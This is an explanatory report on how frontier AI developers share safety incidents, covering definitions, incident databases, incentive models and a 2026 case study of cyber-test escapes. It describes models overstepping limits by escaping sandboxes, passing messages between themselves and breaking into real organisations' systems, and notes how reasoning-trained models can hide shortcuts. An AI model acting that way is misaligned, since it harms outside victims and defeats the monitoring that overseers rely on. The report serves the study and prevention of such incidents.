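# Sharing AI Safety Incidents Among Developers: Mechanisms, Incentives and Precedents from Other Industries

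## What incident sharing is and whom it serves

Incident sharing is the practice of telling other organisations about something that went wrong with an AI system so that they can avoid the same problem. It matters most among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies compete, but they build similar products and share some suppliers, so a flaw that one discovers may also be present in another's systems. Aviation and nuclear power have long had ways to share such knowledge, but in AI the practice is new and patchy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a failure that one organisation discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again.

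### Incidents, near misses, hazards and vulnerabilities

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human and legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A typical case is a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*).

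An AI hazard, in the same scheme, is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 and, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), traced them to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. That misconfiguration was a hazard until a model used it. Perset and Aranda also count near misses, events that could have become incidents, as hazards. If staff had caught the helpline chatbot's advice in a trial run, before any caller read it, that would have been a near miss.

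The OECD's terms do not include "vulnerability", a computer security word for a flaw that somebody can exploit. A vulnerability can exist for a long time without any event occurring. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit, does use the term. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) includes jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, among its examples.

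The OECD's definition of an incident is too narrow for developers because it requires harm. Earlier in 2026, a researcher at Anthropic urged an early version of the company's Mythos model to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and then send the researcher a message. The model succeeded and then found a way to reach the internet at large, Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. If it did no damage there, this was a hazard under the OECD's definitions. A security team would call it an incident because the model got out of a space built to hold it, and other developers would want to know about it for the same reason. For developers, it makes more sense to define an incident as any event in which an AI system, or a failure in how someone built, tested or ran it, caused harm or breached a safety or security limit. A near miss is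 then an event that could have done so but did not.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum separated them in May 2026 along four dimensions:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
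| Direction | Between many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Reporting is usually a legal duty, with a threshold for which events count, while sharing depends on trust and is mostly voluntary. The Forum's members, for example, share under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. Incident sharing is information sharing that starts from a particular event. It fits the Forum's scheme a little awkwardly, because the Forum describes companies as sharing in anticipation of future risks, not in reaction to a trigger. A developer that tells its rivals about last week's failure is both reacting to an event and anticipating future risks.

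To illustrate the distinction, suppose a developer pays a contractor to test how well a new model can break into computers. The contractor's test network should be sealed, but somebody has left a route to the internet open, and the model breaks into a real company's server. An engineer finds the intrusion in the logs the next morning.

The first step is to respond to the incident. The developer stops the tests, closes the route, saves the logs, and calls both the contractor and the company whose server the model entered. It does this under time pressure, before anyone fully understands the cause.

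Meanwhile, the developer's lawyers work out whether the event must be reported. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a company has between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). If a report is required, the developer sends the authority a formal notice with the date, the harm and the steps taken so far, but this process doesn't require it to tell other developers anything.

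Incident sharing reaches other developers that use the same contractor or build test networks the same way. The affected developer tells them which setting was wrong, how to check for it, and what traces to look for in old logs. The developer can leave out the name of the company whose server the model entered, because the recipients don't need it.

If the engineer instead finds the open route before the model does, the only response needed is to correct a setting. There is probably no duty to report, since nothing has happened. But the contractor's other customers may all have the same open route, and only sharing would warn them. The Frontier Model Forum likewise argues that voluntary channels suit near misses and early warning signs better than formal reporting does.

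The Frontier Model Forum also concludes that taking part in a sharing scheme should not by itself trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. That prediction is plausible, but the rule is also convenient for the Forum's members, who are among the companies that reporting laws would bind. A regulator could fairly object to a system in which a company's competitors know about a dangerous event and the authorities do not. One can accept the three definitions without accepting this rule about how to connect them. The Forum noted in its slides of the same title (2026), for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

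### Why the same failure turns up at several developers

Sharing incidents is worthwhile only if a failure at one company could also happen at another. This is likely among frontier developers because they have several things in common.

AI developers train models in similar ways, so they can make similar mistakes. Suppose a developer wants to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without properly doing the task, but accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model might then keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them, which would look like progress to anyone reading the reasoning. Any developer that trains a model to reason in writing could make the same error, and could believe the training had worked unless someone had told it what to check.

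Outsiders can't easily tell how similar companies' training methods are, because the companies keep the details private. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read Google's documents on the model of that name as describing typical methods, and added that many of the statements in them also apply to other frontier labs. This is weak evidence because it is one informed reader's impression.

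Shared suppliers are much easier to document. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help produce training data, has Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. In spring 2026 it confirmed a breach, which Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) traced to an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source software library. Attackers had planted malicious code in a version of the library. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The attack on one library therefore affected three frontier developers through a supplier they shared.

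Companies also depend on the same outsiders for testing. Irregular, a security firm that employs three of the people who wrote *AI Security Priorities*, tests models for frontier developers and governments. Anthropic has named it as the partner in the evaluations behind its July 2026 disclosure. A firm in that position can carry both good practices and bad settings from one client to the next.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to measure their models, create a less obvious link. ExploitGym, a publicly hosted benchmark, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* recounts that when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, they were looking for ExploitGym's solutions, which they had guessed might be on the servers of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Another developer that ran the same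 benchmark would give its models the same reason to look there.

None of this measures how often failures recur. Gekker and colleagues claim that they often do but give no count, and they disclose that some of them work for companies that would gain business from their recommendations. Still, the common dependencies are real, and they are reason enough to send a warning. The warning has to go out quickly because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, models and the ways people deploy them change so fast that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months.

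### Who needs to know, and what they can do about it

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed sharing safety information with other developers, governments and independent experts. Vendors and victims should receive it too, and they usually need it first. Each party can do something the others cannot, so each needs different information.

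In the earlier example, the contractor with the open route is the vendor, so it can correct the fault for all its customers at once, but only if it learns exactly which setting was wrong. The company whose server the model entered instead needs to know when the model got in, which accounts it used and what it read or changed, so that it can close the entry point, replace its passwords and warn its own customers.

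Other developers can use an incident report to search their old logs and check their own networks. Kolt and colleagues also expect them to use such reports to revise their risk thresholds, emergency plans, internal audits and customer screening. To do this, they need to know what caused the incident and which safeguards failed to catch it.

A government authority that hears from several developers may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone, and unlike a company, it can demand more tests or change the rules. If a report concerns a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, national security specialists can assess it using knowledge that companies don't have. Kolt and colleagues would therefore give governments the most information, including details of current and upcoming training runs that rival developers would never see. In their scheme, reports of incidents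 and near misses would go to all three groups.

Independent researchers can check a company's account of its own failure, which the company has reason to soften, and can advise officials who lack the expertise. Members of the public can decide whether to trust a product and what to ask of their lawmakers. Kolt and colleagues leave the public off their list of recipients. This seems right for the working details of an attack, since a description good enough to help a defender will often help an attacker too, but that risk is a weaker reason to withhold the fact that an incident took place.

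### What public databases hold

Anyone can already read about thousands of AI failures. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which is maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative and modeled on aviation's accident records. Its founders hoped that engineers and product managers would use it to avoid repeating one another's mistakes. It held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them in March 2025, according to Richards and colleagues, and 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports a year later, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Each entry collects published reports about one event, mostly from the news and trade press. Members of the public submit the reports, and editors review them. The OECD runs its own monitor, which picks out incidents and hazards from media outlets as the stories appear, according to *Towards a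 common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

An event reaches such a collection only if somebody recognises that an AI system caused the harm, somebody reports it, the database picks up the report, and the event fits the database's definitions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats these steps as filters whose biases multiply. A shocking response from a chatbot in the United States will almost certainly be recorded if it goes viral. Technical failures that injure nobody are the ones developers most need to share, but most of them will not be recorded. Slow harms are missed as well. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event for anyone to report.

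Kolt and colleagues wrote that the AI Incident Database does not track near misses, although the database's definition of an incident includes "near harm". The definition allows near misses, but an editor who works from press reports can add only those that journalists hear about. Journalists are unlikely to hear about or cover a fault that an engineer corrects before it harms anyone.

Even when an event is recorded, the entry seldom contains what an engineer would need. The OECD monitor's entry on the LiteLLM attack, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), opens with a short AI-generated summary. It names the library, Mercor and the group that claimed the attack, and reports Meta's decision to halt its work with Mercor. An engineer checking whether their own systems are at risk needs to know which versions of the library carried the malicious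 code, what the code did once installed, and how to find it. The summary includes none of this, and the entry also mixes in a separate leak of source code from Anthropic.

The AI Incident Database has tried to fill this gap by asking the companies. Since 2023 its editors have marked any official response from a developer or deployer, hoping to learn what went wrong inside the company. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had a response, which may only acknowledge that the event occurred. They conclude that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after a failure than for preventing the next one. Some researchers have tried to identify causes without inside information, for example by having language models infer them from incident reports, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI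 incidents as still at an early stage.

Engineers can learn a great deal from public records of an incident when an official body has investigated it. Richards and colleagues cite Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including technical, organisational and cultural ones. This was possible because the crash was a transport accident and regulators had published detailed investigations of it. No such investigation exists for most events in the AI Incident Database.

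## One disclosure and the reviews it prompted, summer 2026

In summer 2026, several organisations published, within weeks of one another, dated accounts of their own failures. These accounts show how a warning spread from one frontier developer to a competitor, then to a testing firm that both used, and then back to the first developer.

OpenAI issued that first warning after its models reached the internet in July during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. For incident sharing, who knew about each event, when they knew, and whom they told matter more than the technical details.

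### What OpenAI knew before it made the connection

Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw models leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI revealed this three months later in a technical report on the incident. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to models working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark. The staff also noticed the messages but advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

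The activity continued until late on 4 July, when it knocked out an internal software service. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the models' credentials and tightened the controls. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw behind the compromise. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July models were on the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's production systems.

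OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the messages at the time, or did not see why they mattered. That explains only part of what happened. By 5 July the responders knew that an internal service had been compromised, and they suspected the models enough to revoke the models' credentials. OpenAI still resumed testing two days later.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but named no developer. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

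The two companies realised that same day that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI had received another alert on 19 July and, while looking into it, found Hugging Face credentials among files that its models had stored outside the company. It contacted Hugging Face to have them disabled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies had first spoken three days earlier, but until then they had not compared details specific enough to reveal the connection.

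OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, in a post that credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. The credit is accurate for the 19 July alert, but the post omitted the June alert. Three days after the post, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. Forlini (2026) contrasted the 23-page report that Hugging Face published on 27 July with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added the next day.

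OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure, alongside a separate analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The June decision to let the run continue seems to have become public only then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with the signs the company had missed.

### How the warning travelled

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching the records of its own cyber tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and without waiting for the details. It wanted to know whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found suspicious records within hours and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents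 in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic notified those organisations and Irregular, its partner in the tests, on 27 July. It published its account on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's, and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a company would be very unlikely to find these incidents through routine spot checks. Anthropic had a reason to search everything, and knew what to look for, because of OpenAI's disclosure.

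The victims were even less likely to find out on their own. When Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least 88 days passed before anyone told the organisations affected. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

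After Anthropic raised the problem, Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. On 29 July it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from an Irregular test and broken into a real website. OpenAI, which had started this chain of reviews eight days earlier, thus learned of a second incident involving its own models. It disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August in a post on outside testing (OpenAI, 2026).

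Meta followed on 5 August, confirming a press report that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson, who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta told Fortune that it would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

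Other developers could do little with Meta's brief statement. Two days later the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company asking when it had detected the activity, contacted Irregular and notified the victim. She also asked whether Meta had told any federal agency, and whether its models had done anything similar before. She wanted answers by 7 September.

### The UK institute's case

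The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed an incident in the same week as OpenAI and Meta, having found the problem independently. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems, and within about an hour they had stopped the tests and isolated the machines.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in the institute's test, all directed at real people or organisations. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

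AISI's rate of one run in 12 and Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500 measure different things. AISI counted every action outside the limits of the exercise, including failed ones, while Anthropic counted successful intrusions. AISI had also deliberately given the models internet access, to see what they would do under conditions closer to those of a human attacker, whereas most of the runs Anthropic searched may never have had an internet connection.

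AISI's test began four days after OpenAI's disclosure, which was major news in the field. The timing suggests that publishing a warning is not enough. The warning may have had too little effect partly because OpenAI had described an escape from a sealed environment, whereas AISI's environment was open by design. The institute conceded that it had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

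### One vendor and at least six incidents

In August, while assembling records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious. The corrected total is four incidents in seven runs. The earlier rate of 1 in 23,500 was therefore slightly off, but dividing seven by 481 million would not give a better one, because most of the added records had nothing to do with hacking tests.

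The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend), mainly because the models had written in their reasoning that they thought the targets were simulated. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

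Anthropic says it missed the incident and made the hasty diagnosis partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. It was probably right to hurry, because the victims and Irregular's other customers needed to know. But a developer that read only the July account might have corrected its network settings and never examined its models.

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, as did Meta's and the second of OpenAI's. At least six incidents at three competing developers therefore involved the same vendor. The Hugging Face breach and the AISI case are not among them.

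Irregular counts the incidents differently. It told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Irregular's mid-August post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traced the public disclosures to a single test scenario and called them "not materially separate incidents". The scenario's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and models from several customers attacked that website. Its owner may therefore have had intrusions from more than one developer's models.

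This cannot be the full explanation, because Anthropic had written that each of its three July incidents came from a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected more generally in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents can share one root cause and still be separate incidents. Treating them as one is reasonable for an engineer fixing the problem, but not for anyone working out how many organisations need a warning.

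Six is also only a minimum. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected any of its other clients. In its own post, Irregular gave no total and said only that such incidents had occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

Irregular said it held the post back until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. A vendor that serves competing developers can see the same fault at several of them, but it also has commercial reasons to let each speak first. Irregular moved much faster in private, telling OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic.

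### How long each step took

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester recognised it | When it became public | Time from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8–10 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents at Irregular | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident at Irregular | January | August | After 31 August | More than 212 days |
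| OpenAI's incident at Irregular | No date given | 29 July | 4 August | Unknown |
| Meta's incident at Irregular | No date given | No date given | 5 August | Unknown |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | At most 10 days |

Most of the delay came before anyone recognised the incidents. OpenAI published the Hugging Face incident one day after it was recognised, and its case at Irregular after six days. Anthropic took six days to publish its first three incidents, and AISI took no more than seven. Recognising the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents took about three months, and recognising the fourth took at least six months. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how long detection had taken and by the lack of real-time monitoring.

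The table counts the Hugging Face figure from the breach, which makes OpenAI look quicker to disclose. OpenAI disclosed 24 days after the alert on 27 June and about 56 days after the first observation in late May.

Private notices sometimes took almost as long as public ones. AISI told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions on 3 August, six days after stopping the tests and at most a day before the news became public. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and contacted the victims the following Monday.

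### What an earlier private warning could have changed

If OpenAI had privately told other developers on 26 May that its models were reaching the internet from environments where they had no permission to do so, Anthropic could have notified Irregular and the victims by 1 June, eight weeks earlier than it did. This assumes Anthropic would have taken six days, as it did after OpenAI's disclosure in July. The warning would have come too late to prevent the intrusions of January and April, but the victims could have secured their systems sooner. It might also have prevented later incidents at Irregular, because Anthropic would have stopped its tests and Irregular would have disabled the faulty one. The published accounts date too few of the incidents to show how many it would have prevented.

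OpenAI's warning could help Anthropic find its own incidents only if it was phrased broadly, because the causes were different. OpenAI's models had exploited flaws in a piece of software, whereas somebody at Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. A conventional security notice, naming the faulty product and explaining how to update it, would have led Anthropic's engineers to check their copy of JFrog's software but left Irregular's settings unchanged. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure led it to ask more generally whether its own sealed environments were really sealed.

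OpenAI did send the narrower kind of warning when it told JFrog about the first flaw within a day of discovering the compromise, as security teams routinely do when they find a fault in somebody else's product. Developers had no comparable routine for telling each other that models had taken over an internal service, and OpenAI mentions no such message in its account of those weeks. The notice to JFrog could not protect Hugging Face, because the models went on to use a different flaw that nobody had yet reported.

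The decisions that mattered for Hugging Face were made inside OpenAI. The company could have stopped the run on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, or kept its tests suspended after 5 July. It has since begun monitoring models' written reasoning, and estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even with a channel for sharing incidents with other developers, OpenAI would probably have reported nothing during this period. The staff on call did not think the run was worth stopping, so they probably would not have thought it worth reporting to a competitor, and the leaders who might have disagreed did not know enough about it to do so.

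If Anthropic had noticed its January incident at the time and told OpenAI, the staff who saw the June alert would have known that models in hacking tests sometimes attack real companies, and they might have stopped the run. But Anthropic did not notice it then, and a sharing scheme can only pass on incidents that someone has detected.

The best opportunity for a private warning came late and lasted about a day. By 24 July Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems when it had internet access. On 25 July AISI began a test that gave several models, including Mythos 5, internet access. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, two days after AISI shut the test down.

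Neither organisation's account mentions a warning between them, and Anthropic may not have known that the test was about to start. Anthropic was also still working out what had gone wrong, and its first diagnosis turned out to be partly mistaken. But even without a diagnosis, AISI would have had good reason to postpone the test or switch off the internet access if it had known which model was involved and that the model had gone after real targets.

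## Why a developer shares an incident or keeps it quiet

A developer that finds an incident and realises that others may have the same flaw has to decide whether to warn them. A warning mostly benefits other people, while the developer bears the burden.

### What disclosure costs and what it brings

The most obvious risk of sharing an incident is damage to the developer's reputation. Customers may move to a rival that has admitted nothing, even if the rival has the same flaw. Investors may sell their shares. People harmed by the incident learn whom to sue and get a written account to use as evidence. Politicians and regulators start asking questions, as Senator Blunt Rochester did two days after Meta confirmed a single incident in a brief statement. Engineers and lawyers also have to spend time on the report, although they would have done some of that work anyway.

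Disclosure can also reveal a developer's methods. A company that explains how it accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning tells its rivals something about how it trains. Disclosing a wrong setting in a contractor's test network reveals much less. Developers should therefore find it easier to share failures in testing than failures in training. The disclosures of summer 2026 fit this pattern because they were about tests, but those incidents also had outside victims, which made them harder to keep quiet.

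In return, a developer may receive other companies' reports. It also benefits if its warning prevents an accident that would have scared customers away from AI in general or led to harsh new laws. Similarly, nuclear operators have long shared information because an accident at one plant threatens them all. Customers, staff and officials may also give a developer credit for its candour, but it can't count on that. Three days after OpenAI's first post on the Hugging Face breach, the press was reporting that other AI executives wanted more detail.

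### A worked example

Suppose developer A has found and fixed a flaw that developer B still has. The flaw has a 30% chance of causing an accident at B, and a warning from A would halve that risk. An accident would cost A $40 million, through damage to the whole industry, and would cost B and the public $400 million. Disclosing the flaw would cost A $20 million. These numbers are illustrative.

The warning lowers the probability of an accident by 0.15, so it is worth 0.15 × $40 million = $6 million to A and 0.15 × $400 million = $60 million to everyone else. The total gain of $66 million is more than three times the $20 million cost of disclosure, but A would lose $14 million by disclosing, so a selfish A stays silent. Even if A knew that B was certain to have the accident without a warning, A's own gain of $20 million would only cover the cost of disclosure.

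| A's options | Cost to A | Gain to A | Net result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose openly | $20 million | $6 million | Loses $14 million |
| Disclose in confidence | $4 million | $6 million | Gains $2 million |
| Disclose openly, and get access to others' reports worth $14 million | $20 million | $20 million | Breaks even |

Confidentiality changes the result because most of A's costs arise only if customers, courts or journalists find out. If the chance of a leak is one in five, the expected cost falls from $20 million to $4 million. Above 30%, A goes back to staying silent. Companies have some reason to fear leaks. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a 2003 dispute in which a security company cut ties with CERT, a US government-sponsored centre to which companies reported software flaws. The company claimed that CERT had passed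 its findings to third parties, including potential competitors.

The other way to persuade A is to give it other developers' reports only if it contributes its own. Those reports would have to be worth at least $14 million to A. In a group of six, the size of the Frontier Model Forum, that is an average of $2.8 million from each of the five other members. The first developer to join a scheme gets no reports in return. The condition is also hard to enforce, because the other members can't easily tell a developer that has had no incidents from one that is hiding them.

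The example leaves out several things that could change A's decision:

- **Competition for customers.** If B's accident would also bring A $40 million of new business, A's private gain from preventing it falls to zero.
- **More than one rival.** If five rivals have the same flaw, one disclosure could warn them all. A's gain would then be $30 million, assuming that each accident would be independent and would hurt A equally, and A would disclose.
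- **Exposure.** Suppose there is a 50% chance that the incident will come out later anyway, too late to help B, and that this would cost A $40 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $20 million, as much as disclosure, and the $6 million gain makes disclosure the better choice.
- **Concern for others.** A's managers may care about the harm to B and the public. If they gave those losses a quarter of the weight they give their own, A would disclose.

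A warning can also help attackers if it leaks before B has fixed the flaw, which would reduce both A's gain and the total gain.

### Free riding

Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which firms in one sector exchange security warnings. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security, *x*, and what fraction of their security information to share, *θ*. A firm's probability of a breach, *P*, depends on its own spending and on the part of the other firm's spending that reaches it through sharing. If a breach would cost firm 1 an amount *L*₁, it chooses its spending to minimise:

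*P*(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂) × *L*₁ + *x*₁

If some outside body could force the firms to share, both would be better off. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of information from the other firm replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. Suppose that each firm would spend $10 million without sharing, and can share either half of its information or none. The formulas of Gordon and colleagues then give the following spending:

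| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 shares half** | Each spends $6.7 million | Firm 1 spends $10 million, firm 2 spends $5 million |
| **Firm 1 shares nothing** | Firm 1 spends $5 million, firm 2 spends $10 million | Each spends $10 million |

Both firms are equally safe in all four cases, so only the spending matters. If firm 2 shares, firm 1 saves $1.7 million by not sharing. If firm 2 doesn't share, firm 1 spends $10 million whether or not it shares. Neither firm therefore ever gains by sharing, although both would prefer the top left cell to the bottom right.

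Sharing has no direct cost in this model: nobody sues, and no customer leaves. Firm 1 holds back because firm 2 would respond to its information by spending less on security, and would then have less to share in return. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to choose for themselves will share nothing. (The inequality printed in their proposition points the wrong way, but the explanation below it is correct.)

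Forcing firms to share removes this problem, but each firm still spends too little because it ignores the benefit of its spending to the other. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own spending so far that its probability of a breach rises from 0.00185 to 0.00194. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than the added risk is expected to cost it. The equivalent for AI developers would be searching their own logs less carefully because they expect a competitor to warn them. That would be a serious loss, since most of the delay in 2026 came before anyone had noticed the incidents.

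Gordon and colleagues left out rivalry so they could look for less obvious obstacles to sharing. They assumed that a breach at one firm neither helps nor hurts the other. Their evidence from real companies is thin. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. Free riding could explain those figures, but so could embarrassment or having no ISAC to tell.

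Gal-Or and Ghose added competition to the model. Two firms sell similar products, choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing now has a direct cost, because information about a firm's breaches may leak and drive its customers away. But customers also trust a firm more, and buy more from it, when they know its rival shares security information with it.

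Surprisingly, firms in the model share more when their products are closer substitutes. If firm 1's information makes firm 2's product more attractive, firm 2 can charge more, and firm 1 then has less need to cut its own price. Sharing therefore softens price competition, which benefits the firms most when close substitutes would otherwise make that competition fiercest. Without the boost to demand, the firms share nothing. Even with it, they share less than would maximise their joint profits, and fall further short of what would be best for society.

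Free riding becomes a problem again when the cost of security grows with sales. Shared information then lowers a rival's cost per sale, so the rival can undercut the firm that helped it. In AI, a warning about a bad setting saves a rival the one-off cost of an incident, while a cheaper monitoring method saves it money on every conversation. Developers would probably be more protective of the monitoring method. But frontier developers also compete to have the most capable model, and neither paper accounts for that competition.

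As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of a sharing scheme for the losses that other members actually suffer, minus a fixed rebate. The rebate equals the losses the others would expect if everyone did what was best for the group. This gives each firm a reason to keep everyone's losses down. In the worked example, charging A for a quarter of the losses to B and the public would be enough to make A disclose. But whoever runs the scheme has to verify the losses and know how likely accidents are, and for AI those probabilities are mostly guesswork.

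Insurance could achieve something similar without anyone having to calculate the ideal charge. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents and consider requiring a forensic report before they settle a major claim. It also raises the possibility of a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers. Each developer would then bear part of the cost of the others' accidents and have a reason to help prevent them.

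This is still some way off. Trout and colleagues say that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under insurance policies that were written for other purposes and don't price it. They also warn that many parts of their plan depend on other parts that don't yet exist. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would gain from a larger market, but the point about who bears the losses doesn't depend on that.

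### What Anthropic withheld from METR's report

In autumn 2026 Anthropic redacted safety evidence from a METR report before publication, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions in full, but the redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

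Outsiders had good reason to want that evidence. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions as a tradeoff in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

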